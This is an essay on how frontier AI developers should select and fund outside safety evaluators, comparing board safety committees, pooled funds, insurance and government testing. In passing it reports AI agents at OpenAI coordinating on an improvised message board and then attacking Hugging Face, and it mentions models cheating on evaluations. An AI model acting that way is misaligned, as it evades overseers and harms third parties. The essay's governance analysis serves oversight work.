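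Gyges also thinks METR is far too small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. A reviewer doesn't need as many people as the company it reviews, and one METR researcher found several vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. But Amodei wanted evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents, which requires much wider coverage than searching one system for weaknesses.

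The last objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Refusing payment doesn't prevent this. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 was unpaid, but METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could still review and edit the summary.

Some of this criticism applies more to Amodei's comparison than to METR. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and it described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. That defence is weaker now that METR publishes conclusions about risk after working inside the companies.

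### Whether donors have a hold of their own

Donors may have ties to developers as well. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman suggests that readers would be suspicious of this pattern if the companies were BP and Shell.

Gyges traces one such connection to METR. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, funded the research centre from which METR grew. Gyges says Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and that its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR appears to have mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving. But according to Gyges, METR recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded,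 which at AVERI's rate would pay METR's staff for about seven months. Gyges suspects Coefficient Giving intended the money for METR, but admits having no proof.

Donors could bias an evaluator in either direction. A donor with a stake in Anthropic has reason to welcome good news about Claude, while one who gives out of fear of an AI catastrophe may be readier to believe bad news. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. METR's findings don't clearly fit either bias. The Frontier Risk Report contained both alarming and reassuring conclusions, and METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold. This is only weak evidence that METR is unbiased, since a biased evaluator could also publish mixed findings.

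Donors probably influence what evaluators study more than what they conclude. METR concentrates on catastrophic risks, especially the loss of human control over AI, and attracts donors who share that concern. The mapping study of system cards suggests that a few funders support much of the field. If so, risks that interest those funders less may go unexamined.

Still, a foundation has less power over METR than a paying developer would. It doesn't lose sales when a launch is delayed, and it can't deny METR access to a model. METR can also look for another foundation, but only OpenAI can give it access to OpenAI's unreleased systems. These advantages shrink if one donor provides most of the money or has a large investment in a developer. METR says it relies on a wide range of independent donors, but its website lists their names without amounts. Readers could check if METR published percentages,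 as Transluce does, and broke them down by donor and by any stake the donor holds in an AI company.

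## The case for letting a board safety committee choose and pay

A developer can pay its evaluators without letting its executives hire them. The board could leave the hiring to a safety committee, a group of directors responsible for overseeing model safety. The committee would choose the evaluator, agree the fee, receive the report and decide whether to renew the contract. The company would pay the fee, and its executives would have to cooperate.

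For more than 20 years, US law has required listed companies to have an audit committee of the board hire their financial auditors, so that executives don't choose the people who check their accounts. In the same way, a board safety committee would hire the outside evaluators who test a developer's AI models.

### Enron and the audit committee

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting and other services. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for the other work. When Andersen partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, they noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and they kept it. The next month, Andersen removed Carl Bass from Enron matters after Enron complained about him. Bass, an in-house expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron went bankrupt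 that December, after hiding large debts in partnerships that it kept off its books.

Enron already had an audit committee, but the company was also paying one of the committee's members, John Wakeham, $6,000 a month as a consultant. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, Congress therefore specified who could sit on an audit committee and what powers it must have. The Act also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required the audit committee to approve any others in advance.

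The provisions on audit committees became section 10A(m) of the Securities Exchange Act. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, implemented them in 2003 through Rule 10A-3, set out in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*. The rule requires stock exchanges to refuse to list a company that doesn't comply, after giving it a chance to fix the problem. That is a severe penalty, and no law imposes anything similar on a developer that lacks a safety committee.

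### The same powers for a safety committee

The full rule, eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, requires every committee member to be an independent director. Apart from directors' pay, members may not accept consulting, advisory or other fees from the company, and a fee to a member's spouse or law firm counts as a fee to the member. Members also may not be "affiliated" with the company, which excludes anyone who controls it. A safety committee under this rule would have no executives and no paid consultants like Wakeham. It could still include the head of a business that relies on the developer's models, because the ban covers fees the company pays to the director.

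The committee must be directly responsible for appointing, paying, retaining and overseeing the auditor. Shareholders may still vote on the choice, but the committee nominates the auditor. A safety committee would use this power mainly through the engagement letter, the contract that sets out the work. In the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI decided what METR could see and had a legal right to block some of its conclusions. A safety committee could instead specify in the letter which models the evaluator will test, what internal information it will get, how many tokens it may use and what the company may remove from the published report.

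The audit committee also resolves disagreements between management and the auditor. Auditors must tell it which alternative accounting treatments they have discussed with management and which one they prefer. A similar duty would work well for AI evaluators. METR, for example, produced three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, depending on how it counted cheating. An evaluator with this duty would have to give the committee all three, even if it had agreed with management to publish only one.

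Just as a financial auditor reports directly to the audit committee, an evaluator would send its draft to the safety committee before management could edit it. Management could still correct factual errors and ask for the removal of trade secrets. But the committee could compare the original with the final version and ask why a paragraph was removed.

The committee would also control renewal and dismissal. Under another US rule, a listed company that changes auditor must announce it within four business days and disclose recent disagreements, and the departing auditor must write a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. A developer could promise the same for evaluators. If METR or Apollo Research lost an engagement after a harsh report, the public would then learn of the dispute from both sides.

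Rule 10A-3 lets the audit committee hire its own lawyers and other advisers. A safety committee would probably need this power even more, since part-time directors may be unable to judge whether a test for sabotage was sound. Without technical advisers, they would have to ask management which evaluator to hire. The rule also requires a way for employees to complain anonymously. An engineer could use a similar channel to tell the safety committee that an evaluator had received incomplete logs.

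Finally, the U.S. Code requires the company to provide "appropriate funding, as determined by the audit committee". Because the committee decides how much is enough, a finance director can't punish the committee by cutting its budget. The sums would be small for a frontier developer. At the rate implied by AVERI's budget, ten full-time evaluators would cost about $4.6 million a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the evaluators' annual cost would be less than 0.03% of that one quarter's revenue.

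### What has to be true for *r* to fall

These arrangements are meant to lower *r*, the chance that an evaluator loses its client for reporting a problem plainly. In the earlier example, reporting cost the evaluator $2 million on average and silence cost $1 million. If a safety committee reduced *r* from 0.5 to 0.2, reporting would cost $800,000, which is $200,000 less than silence.

Whether *r* would fall that far depends on how often the committee overrules management. Suppose management would still want to drop the evaluator after half of all harsh reports, and the committee would agree in 40% of those cases. Then *r* is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. If the committee agreed more than half the time, *r* would rise above 0.25 and the evaluator would again gain by staying silent. Full legal control of the contract is therefore not enough if the committee usually follows management's advice. The calculation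 also assumes that the directors want to hear bad news. A director who would rather not know about a problem might drop an evaluator that management was happy to keep.

Management must also have no other way to punish the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator in the example does other business with the developer worth $6 million, and management would end that business after half of all harsh reports. That adds $3 million to the expected cost of a harsh report, raising it to $3.8 million even with a supportive committee. Accenture faces this risk at Anthropic. A committee could protect its evaluation work, but management could still scale back the two companies' joint business selling Claude. Sarbanes-Oxley dealt with the same problem by limiting what else auditors could sell to their clients.

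The evaluator also has to believe that the committee will protect it, because the evaluator acts on its own estimate of *r*. A new committee has no record of protecting evaluators. It could offer a multi-year contract or publish its reasons for any dismissal, but the most convincing evidence would be an evaluator that had delayed a major launch and still had the job a year later.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

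OpenAI's safety committee, which belongs to the board of the non-profit that controls the for-profit company, has considerable power over releases. When OpenAI converted the for-profit into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments about how the committee would work. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On these matters, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

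The chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and is not allowed to sit on the company's own board. When OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body in September 2024, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, had delayed others by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, reports this testimony and calls it encouraging, but complains that OpenAI has given few details. A committee that has held up a launch might well keep an evaluator that management disliked. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and it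 may have met no pushback because the delays did OpenAI little harm.

Neither attorney general's document assigns the hiring of evaluators to anyone. The California memorandum allows the attorney general to hire experts to review major transactions at the non-profit's expense, but it has no such clause for tests of models. OpenAI's communications and legal team approved METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that management handled that engagement. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, but that doesn't show that the committee chose METR and Redwood Research to examine the incident.

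The memorandum has something close to a funding clause, which requires the company to give the non-profit the staff, technology and support it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the full non-profit board decides, whereas an audit committee sets its own budget. As of September 2026, nine of the non-profit board's ten directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had promised to have a second director who served only on the non-profit board by late October, but had not yet named one. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the non-profit had any dedicated staff to help it oversee the company.

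The Hugging Face incident is a good argument for sending evaluators' reports straight to the committee. In May, OpenAI employees noticed that AI agents were communicating on an improvised message board, but did not understand its significance. The agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. Kolter is entitled to all the safety information that the company's board receives, but that doesn't help if employees never report a problem to the board. An embedded evaluator with a duty to report to Kolter could have told him directly, if it had noticed the message board and understood why it mattered.

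Not For Private Gain also counts six of OpenAI's ten directors as having commercial links to the company or its market. For example, the Poe service run by D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer, and two directors who joined in July run companies that buy from OpenAI. D'Angelo would probably still pass Rule 10A-3's test on fees, because Quora pays OpenAI, not the reverse. A safety committee that copied the audit rule unchanged would miss this kind of conflict.

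### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in writing down who chooses outside evaluators. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has the company select outside reviewers for its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers from its models, but requires it to consult its board and get the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can also demand an outside review. It gained both powers in April.

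The Trust is a separate body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Since the company listed on the stock market in November, a special share owned by the seven founders has carried a majority of the vote for the other three seats (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The trustees choose their own successors, so neither management nor ordinary shareholders appoint the people who elect most of the board.

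A right to approve reviewers is weaker than a right to choose them, because the Trust can reject a reviewer that looks too soft but can't insist on a demanding one that Anthropic never proposed. The policy also doesn't give the Trust control over the reviewer's fee or dismissal. The approval right may still lower *r* a little, because if Anthropic replaced a reviewer after a critical report, it would need the Trust's approval for the new one.

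The policy also bars reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic, and bars the people doing the review from having family, romantic or household ties to anyone there. Reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of the board and the Trust. Apart from confidential information, they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

But Anthropic is required to commission a full outside review only if the report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Otherwise, a review happens only if Anthropic plans one or the Trust requests one. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Trust. The board and the Trust must approve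 the report only if Anthropic's case rests heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway. The rule on approving reviewers applies to reviewers of Risk Reports, and the policy doesn't expressly extend it to embedded evaluators such as Accenture.

As a listed company, Anthropic needs an audit committee for its accounts. Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies" such as Anthropic from some governance rules, but Rule 10A-3, which requires every member of the audit committee to be independent, has no such exemption. It gives newly listed companies up to a year to comply. Anthropic's board also has a Nominating and Governance Committee. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, says this committee can object to the Trust's choice for one of its four seats and send the decision to a vote of employees. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives neither committee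 a role in choosing outside reviewers.

The Trust's majority on the board is also less secure than it sounds. In October, one of the Trust's four seats was empty, leaving three Trust directors and three others. loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing for its listing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

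### Google and Meta

Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are both listed, so their audit committees must hire their outside accountants. Neither company has to have a board committee hire its AI evaluators. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework sends serious findings to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and does not give a board committee the job of hiring outside evaluators.

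Meta has had to adopt something closer to the audit model for privacy. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency. The settlement required an independent privacy committee on its board, and an outside assessor of its privacy programme who would report directly to that committee every quarter. It doesn't cover tests for dangerous capabilities, so Meta's management is free to hire AI evaluators. But Meta already has experience of an outside reviewer reporting to directors on a technical subject, and could extend the practice to its models.

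### Directors who own shares or owe their seats to management

If a board safety committee sets the evaluator's budget and signs the contract, an executive who dislikes a report can't stop the next payment. The money still comes from the developer, but it gives management influence only if management can withhold it. This argument is convincing only if the committee is independent of the executives, and its members may own shares in the company or owe their seats to its leaders.

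Rule 10A-3 does little to limit how many shares a director can own. A director who isn't an executive can hold up to 10% of a class of voting stock without being presumed to control the company. In a company worth $1 trillion, that stake could be worth up to $100 billion. Share ownership may even help an audit committee, because false accounts mainly harm shareholders, so a director who owns shares has a reason to want honest ones.

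AI safety is different, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares, while shareholders would gain from an early launch. If a critical report delays a launch and lowers the share price by 4%, a director who owns $5 million of shares loses $200,000. Members of a safety committee should therefore be paid in cash and own no stock, which is a stricter rule than an audit committee needs. Anthropic already requires something similar of its trustees. OpenAI's directors must set shareholders' interests aside when they decide about safety, but that duty doesn't require them to give up any investments of their own.

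Committee members' dependence on management for their seats is easier to fix. Anthropic could form a safety committee entirely from directors the Trust elects. Other developers could give members a single fixed term and allow removal only for misconduct. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives a related reason for setting up the Trust: being a public benefit corporation doesn't make directors directly accountable to anyone except shareholders.

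Directors have some legal reason to want independent information. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board had allegedly made no effort to set up a system for monitoring food safety. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies too. In a similar lawsuit, a director who had commissioned an outside evaluation would have a stronger defense than one who had relied on management's assurances. But shareholders bring these lawsuits to recover the company's losses, so the lawsuits offer little protection against a risk that mostly threatens other people.

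A board can also take back powers it has given a committee. Anthropic's board can, after consulting the Trust, change the Responsible Scaling Policy, including the Trust's right to approve reviewers. At OpenAI, the non-profit must give the California attorney general advance notice of any material change to the Safety and Security Committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require the attorney general's consent.

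## The case for taking the choice out of the company

Even an independent board safety committee is part of the company whose models it oversees. On the strictest view, the conflict of interest remains whenever anyone within the company chooses the evaluator, so someone outside the company should choose.

Uma Kalkar and three colleagues argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) that developers should pay for evaluation but have almost no say in who carries it out. A developer would then no longer directly control *r*, the chance that an evaluator loses its client by reporting plainly. But *r* would not fall to zero, because whoever chooses the evaluator instead may have their own reasons to dislike a harsh report.

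The main designs divide the powers as follows:

| Design | Where the money comes from | Who collects it and pays the evaluator | Who picks the evaluator | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory pooled fund | Fees that the law requires from developers | A fund administrator | The fund's allocation committee | A licensing body, or the committee by giving it no more work |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Contributions from developers, perhaps with some from charities | An independent non-profit | The non-profit | The non-profit |
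| Compulsory insurance | Developers' insurance premiums | The insurer | The insurer, which the developer picks | The insurer, though the developer can change insurers |
| Government testing | Taxes | A government institute | The institute, which uses its own staff | Ministers, by cutting its budget or closing it |

### A compulsory pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues write about independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private evaluators that a government licenses. Their fund would work like this:

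1. A law makes developers pay in advance. Fees depend on the expected workload and the complexity of the assessment, and a publicly accountable body approves them.
2. A designation body decides which evaluators qualify for which kinds of work. An evaluator that qualifies to assess AI tutors in classrooms could not automatically test a model's hacking ability.
3. Evaluators bid for each job by submitting a plan. It names the question, the version of the model, the methods and the evidence they will need.
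4. An allocation committee picks the winner. Its members serve fixed terms and stand aside if they have a conflict of interest. They check expertise, security and staffing first, and compare prices only among the bids that pass.
5. The developer can challenge the choice, but only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification.
6. The fund administrator pays the evaluator in stages, for example when it has collected its data, delivered its evidence and submitted its final report.

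The evaluator earns its fee if competent people did the work and either followed the plan or justified any changes. The administrator doesn't need to see the findings. Kalkar and colleagues rule out bonuses for favourable results. They also rule out bonuses for finding more failures, which could tempt an evaluator to exaggerate trivial faults.

The fund would also hold a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat. This should raise *d*, the chance of exposure. If *d* rose from 0.1 to 0.3 in the earlier example, silence would cost the evaluator $3 million on average, against $2 million for reporting, so the evaluator would do better to report even if *r* did not fall.

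The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has proposed a clearinghouse along similar lines. It would accredit and fund evaluators and act as a neutral go-between in assigning them to audits.

The greatest danger in these schemes is political capture. A government eager to win an AI race could fill the committee with people who prefer mild reports, and one with a grudge against a particular developer could fill it with people who prefer harsh ones. A single fund also makes each evaluator more dependent on one client. Suppose an evaluator works on five developers through the fund, and each is worth $4 million to the evaluator. Losing the fund's business would then cost it $20 million. If silence still costs $1 million, the evaluator is better off reporting only when the chance of losing that business is below 5%, compared with 25% when the client was a single developer.

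Kalkar and colleagues recognise the danger that the designation body could be captured. They suggest it may be wise to protect it from political shifts and government pay caps, and note that it need not be part of the government. They also want different organisations to set the rules, license evaluators and settle disputes. But their fund administrator, although separately governed, sits under the designation body, so anyone who captured that body could decide which evaluators are on the list and might influence which of them get the work.

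Drawing names at random from the list would leave the committee less to decide, and researchers have tried random assignment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Random selection would not correct a biased list, and it needs a reasonably long one. The pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. This also strengthens the developer's right to challenge an evaluator, because other evaluators probably have social ties to developers' staff much like METR's. A developer could object to whichever evaluator it feared most and be right about the conflict, so the fund would need to apply the same standard to evaluators the developer liked.

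Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the fund on training, new evaluators and methods that anyone can reuse. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) offers an economic argument for this. In its model, a test question best separates strong AI models from weaker ones when its difficulty is close to what the strongest models can do. As models improve, testers must keep replacing easy questions with harder ones. Only a few experts can write these, so each increase in difficulty costs more than the last.

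Private test-makers spend too little on developing better tests because they capture only part of the value. If a company captures 20% of the public benefit of a better test, it will stop investing once another dollar produces less than $5 of benefit. A pooled fund could keep investing until another dollar produced only $1 of benefit. Training new experts would still take years, so a fund that opened next year would have to choose among mostly the same evaluators that developers use now.

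### A levy on capital spending

Developers could also set up a fund without waiting for a law. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring the first members together and provide the initial funding. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and select and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference.

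Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this would be about $10 million to $50 million for each company, assuming that leading companies each have capital spending of between $19 billion and $100 billion.

Those figures are already far too low. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) gives the plans of four companies for 2026:

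| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 | 0.05% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | $110 million |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | $102.5 million |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | $85 million |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | $72.5 million |
| Total | Up to about $740 billion | $370 million |

At the rate implied by AVERI's budget, $370 million would pay for about 800 evaluation staff for a year. The real sum would be smaller, because some of the spending, such as that on Amazon's warehouses, has nothing to do with general-purpose AI. If half the spending counted, the fund would get $185 million from these four companies, a little less than Anthropic expects to put into its partnership with Accenture each year.

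A more awkward problem is that the formula counts capital spending, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, and rent is normally an operating cost. The levy could therefore charge Amazon and Microsoft a great deal for building data centres while charging the developers that use them very little. A levy on all spending on computing power, bought or rented, would fit the purpose better.

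A pool also makes it harder for a developer to punish one evaluator. If five developers contribute equally and one leaves after a harsh report, the fund loses a fifth of its income, but all the evaluators it supports share the loss. The people who run the fund would feel the threat more, though, and might start giving that developer's evaluations to a more lenient evaluator.

Koivula and Tlaie would replace an evaluator after a set period so that it doesn't grow too close to one developer. If its term can't be renewed, the evaluator also has no reason to write a mild report in the hope of another contract. The drawback is that each replacement loses what the previous evaluator learned about the developer. If a new team needs six months to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models, it spends a quarter of a two-year term doing so. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers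 release a model about every two months, so the developer would release about three models in that time.

Overlapping terms would reduce this loss. The fund could appoint two evaluators for each developer and replace one every year, so that a newcomer always worked beside a team that knew the systems. The newcomer might also notice what its predecessor had missed or left out, which would again raise *d*. But this would take more qualified people than the field has.

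### Meta's Oversight Board and the next top-up

Meta has already tried paying for independent review through a separate trust. Its Oversight Board hears appeals against decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta created the trust in 2019 to support the board, initially with $130 million. A company owned by the trust, not by Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and no one can end a contract without the trustees' agreement.

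The trust agreement, in the version that the Oversight Board (2025) publishes, is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. But the agreement doesn't oblige Meta or anyone else to add more money, apart from one exception in the section on liability and indemnity.

Meta also has a good deal of power over the trustees. It appoints them, and they can't amend the agreement without its consent. It can tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, during the last six months of any term and the first twelve months of a renewed one. A renewed term lasts three years, so Meta can dismiss the trustee during half of it.

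In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, had signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Its staff expected another round of layoffs. The following month, board co-chair Paolo Carozza announced new money from Meta in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, and said it secures the board's operations through 2028. He gave no amount and no promise for later years.

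Platformer attributed the cuts to changing priorities and the cost of building AI infrastructure, and there is no sign that Meta was punishing the board for a decision. The board is still in a weak position, because its members know that Meta will decide whether to put more money into the trust. The trust keeps them from losing their pay over a ruling now, but that protection weakens as the money runs down, much as a long contract protects an evaluator less as it nears its end.

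A fund for AI evaluation could avoid this with compulsory fees, or with an endowment large enough to cover its spending from investment returns. To spend $100 million a year indefinitely at a 4% return after inflation, it would need $2.5 billion. That is about a third of 1% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend on capital projects in 2026.

An AI fund would also need the power to begin an evaluation without an invitation, because even a well-funded reviewer can run short of work if the company decides what to send it. Platformer's sources also said that Meta had been referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board.

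### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

A pooled fund relies on public officials or committees to recognise good evaluators. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, doubts that they can. He argues that a government with enough expertise to second-guess evaluators would have much less reason to rely on private ones. He would instead require developers to buy liability insurance.

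The developer would choose an insurer and pay it a premium. The insurer would assess the developer with its own specialists, or hire an independent evaluator, and then set a price and conditions. It would monitor the developer throughout the policy and reassess the risk after a major change, such as a new frontier training run. If the developer's models harmed other people, the insurer would pay the claims. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could afford to pay, and it could do both without judging whether a model is safe.

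This leaves the first choice with the developer, which could shop around for a lenient insurer. Weil answers that leniency costs the insurer money. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion of insured harm. The annual premium should then be $20 million, before the insurer's costs and profit. An insurer that charged $10 million to win the business would lose $10 million a year on average. An evaluator paid a fee could underestimate the risk by as much and lose nothing unless somebody noticed.

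Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who wanted honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this arrangement still works because a faulty kettle usually endangers the people who bought it, so buyers care about the mark. A frontier model can harm people who never bought it, so its customers have less reason to insist on a strict test.

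Cyber insurers offer a less encouraging precedent. In 2012, the US government hoped they would discover which protections worked and reward companies for adopting them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, found that most insurers instead set prices by a company's revenue and industry. They relied on questionnaires, which might establish that a company used encryption but not whether it used it well. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 then took them by surprise. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same of AI insurance, where loss data is scarce and soon out of date, and where insurers competing for customers will skip expensive assessments.

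Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses. Insurers can charge more when they are unsure of the risk, which would give developers a reason to make their models easier to evaluate. A computer security insurer with thousands of ordinary customers can't afford to investigate each one deeply, but a handful of frontier developers paying tens of millions of dollars would be worth investigating properly.

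Even so, losing money on average may not discipline an insurer quickly enough. If the chance of a claim is 2% a year, there is about an 82% chance of no claims in ten years. The lenient insurer in the example would probably look very profitable for a decade, and the managers who set its prices might have retired by the time it had to pay. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* notes that before 2008 insurers misjudged opaque mortgage investments so badly that some needed bailouts, even though their own money was at stake.

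Most insurers don't want to cover AI liability yet. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that they are adding exclusions for AI, and that the few that offer cover lack independent evaluations to base prices on. A legal requirement to buy insurance would create customers but not the evaluations, so insurers would still depend on the same small group of evaluators that a pooled fund would use.

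The hardest problem is that an insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the insurer could pay at most $5 billion before going bankrupt. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $5 million, or 0.5% of that. So the insurer has almost no financial reason to investigate the danger that worries people most. Weil concedes that for such extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

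Several proposals would put more money behind the largest risks:

- Every frontier developer could be liable for a share of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as American nuclear operators are. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that developers would then have reason to monitor one another and share safety research.
- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds. Investors put up the money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but stand to lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. This guarantees that the money exists, up to the size of the bond.
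- Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme in which developers pay a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power it uses. A fee based on computing power alone would be easy to calculate, but a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one.

Weil adds that courts could award punitive damages for near misses, and that the same precautions often prevent both small and large disasters. The failures that let OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, for instance, could also contribute to a much larger disaster. The argument is persuasive for containment and security, but less so for a model that can help build a biological weapon, because there may be no smaller insured losses to give an insurer a reason to check for that danger. Weil would keep public oversight for risks that premiums don't reflect.

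### Testing by government institutes

A government can also do the testing itself. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) receives £66 million a year in public funding and has more than 100 technical staff, including senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It has tested over 30 advanced models, some of them before release. Developers don't pay the institute, choose its staff or decide whether it stays open. Officials can also use secret intelligence about weapons or cyberattacks that a private evaluator might never see.

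Its budget is less than half of what Anthropic expects to spend each year on its partnership with Accenture. Civil service salaries may also make it hard to keep good people. To get round this, FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the US Department of Commerce set up a publicly funded research centre outside the normal government structure. The centre could recruit from the same pool of people as the industry while staying independent of commercial interests.

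Political capture threatens a government institute more directly than a pooled fund, because ministers control the institute's budget and may badly want a developer to succeed. They may be courting its investment or buying its models for the armed forces. Ministers could then press the institute to soften a report even if the developer never asked them to. A director with a fixed term and a legal duty to publish whatever secrecy rules allow would have some protection.

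Testing by several governments would probably help more. If American and British institutes both examined a model before its release, neither government could be sure that suppressing its own institute's findings would keep a problem hidden. That protection depends on the developer giving both institutes access, and UK AISI describes its access as collaboration with companies.

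## What laws and agreements in 2026 say about who chooses and pays

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. California and Connecticut have passed laws to approve or register evaluators, but neither state requires developers to hire one. A bill in Congress would go further than the Illinois law. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to use outside evaluators. All of these measures leave the choice of evaluator mainly to the developer.

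### Who has to be evaluated

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must hire a third party for an annual audit, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York have similar transparency rules for frontier developers, but only Illinois requires an audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

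The auditor has to check whether the developer complied with the Act, which is narrower than checking whether its models are safe. The Act requires a developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, so a developer that followed a weak plan could pass the audit. The plan must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks, and at each launch the developer must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. But the developer doesn't have to commission tests like the ones METR ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

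A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $1 million every eight minutes.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would impose two separate duties. One is an annual audit, much like the one in Illinois, for frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. This would cover some companies that the Illinois law does not, such as a start-up that spends $1 billion a year on AI but earns only $200 million. Each day of a violation would carry a separate penalty of up to $1 million, so skipping the audit for a year could cost up to $365 million.

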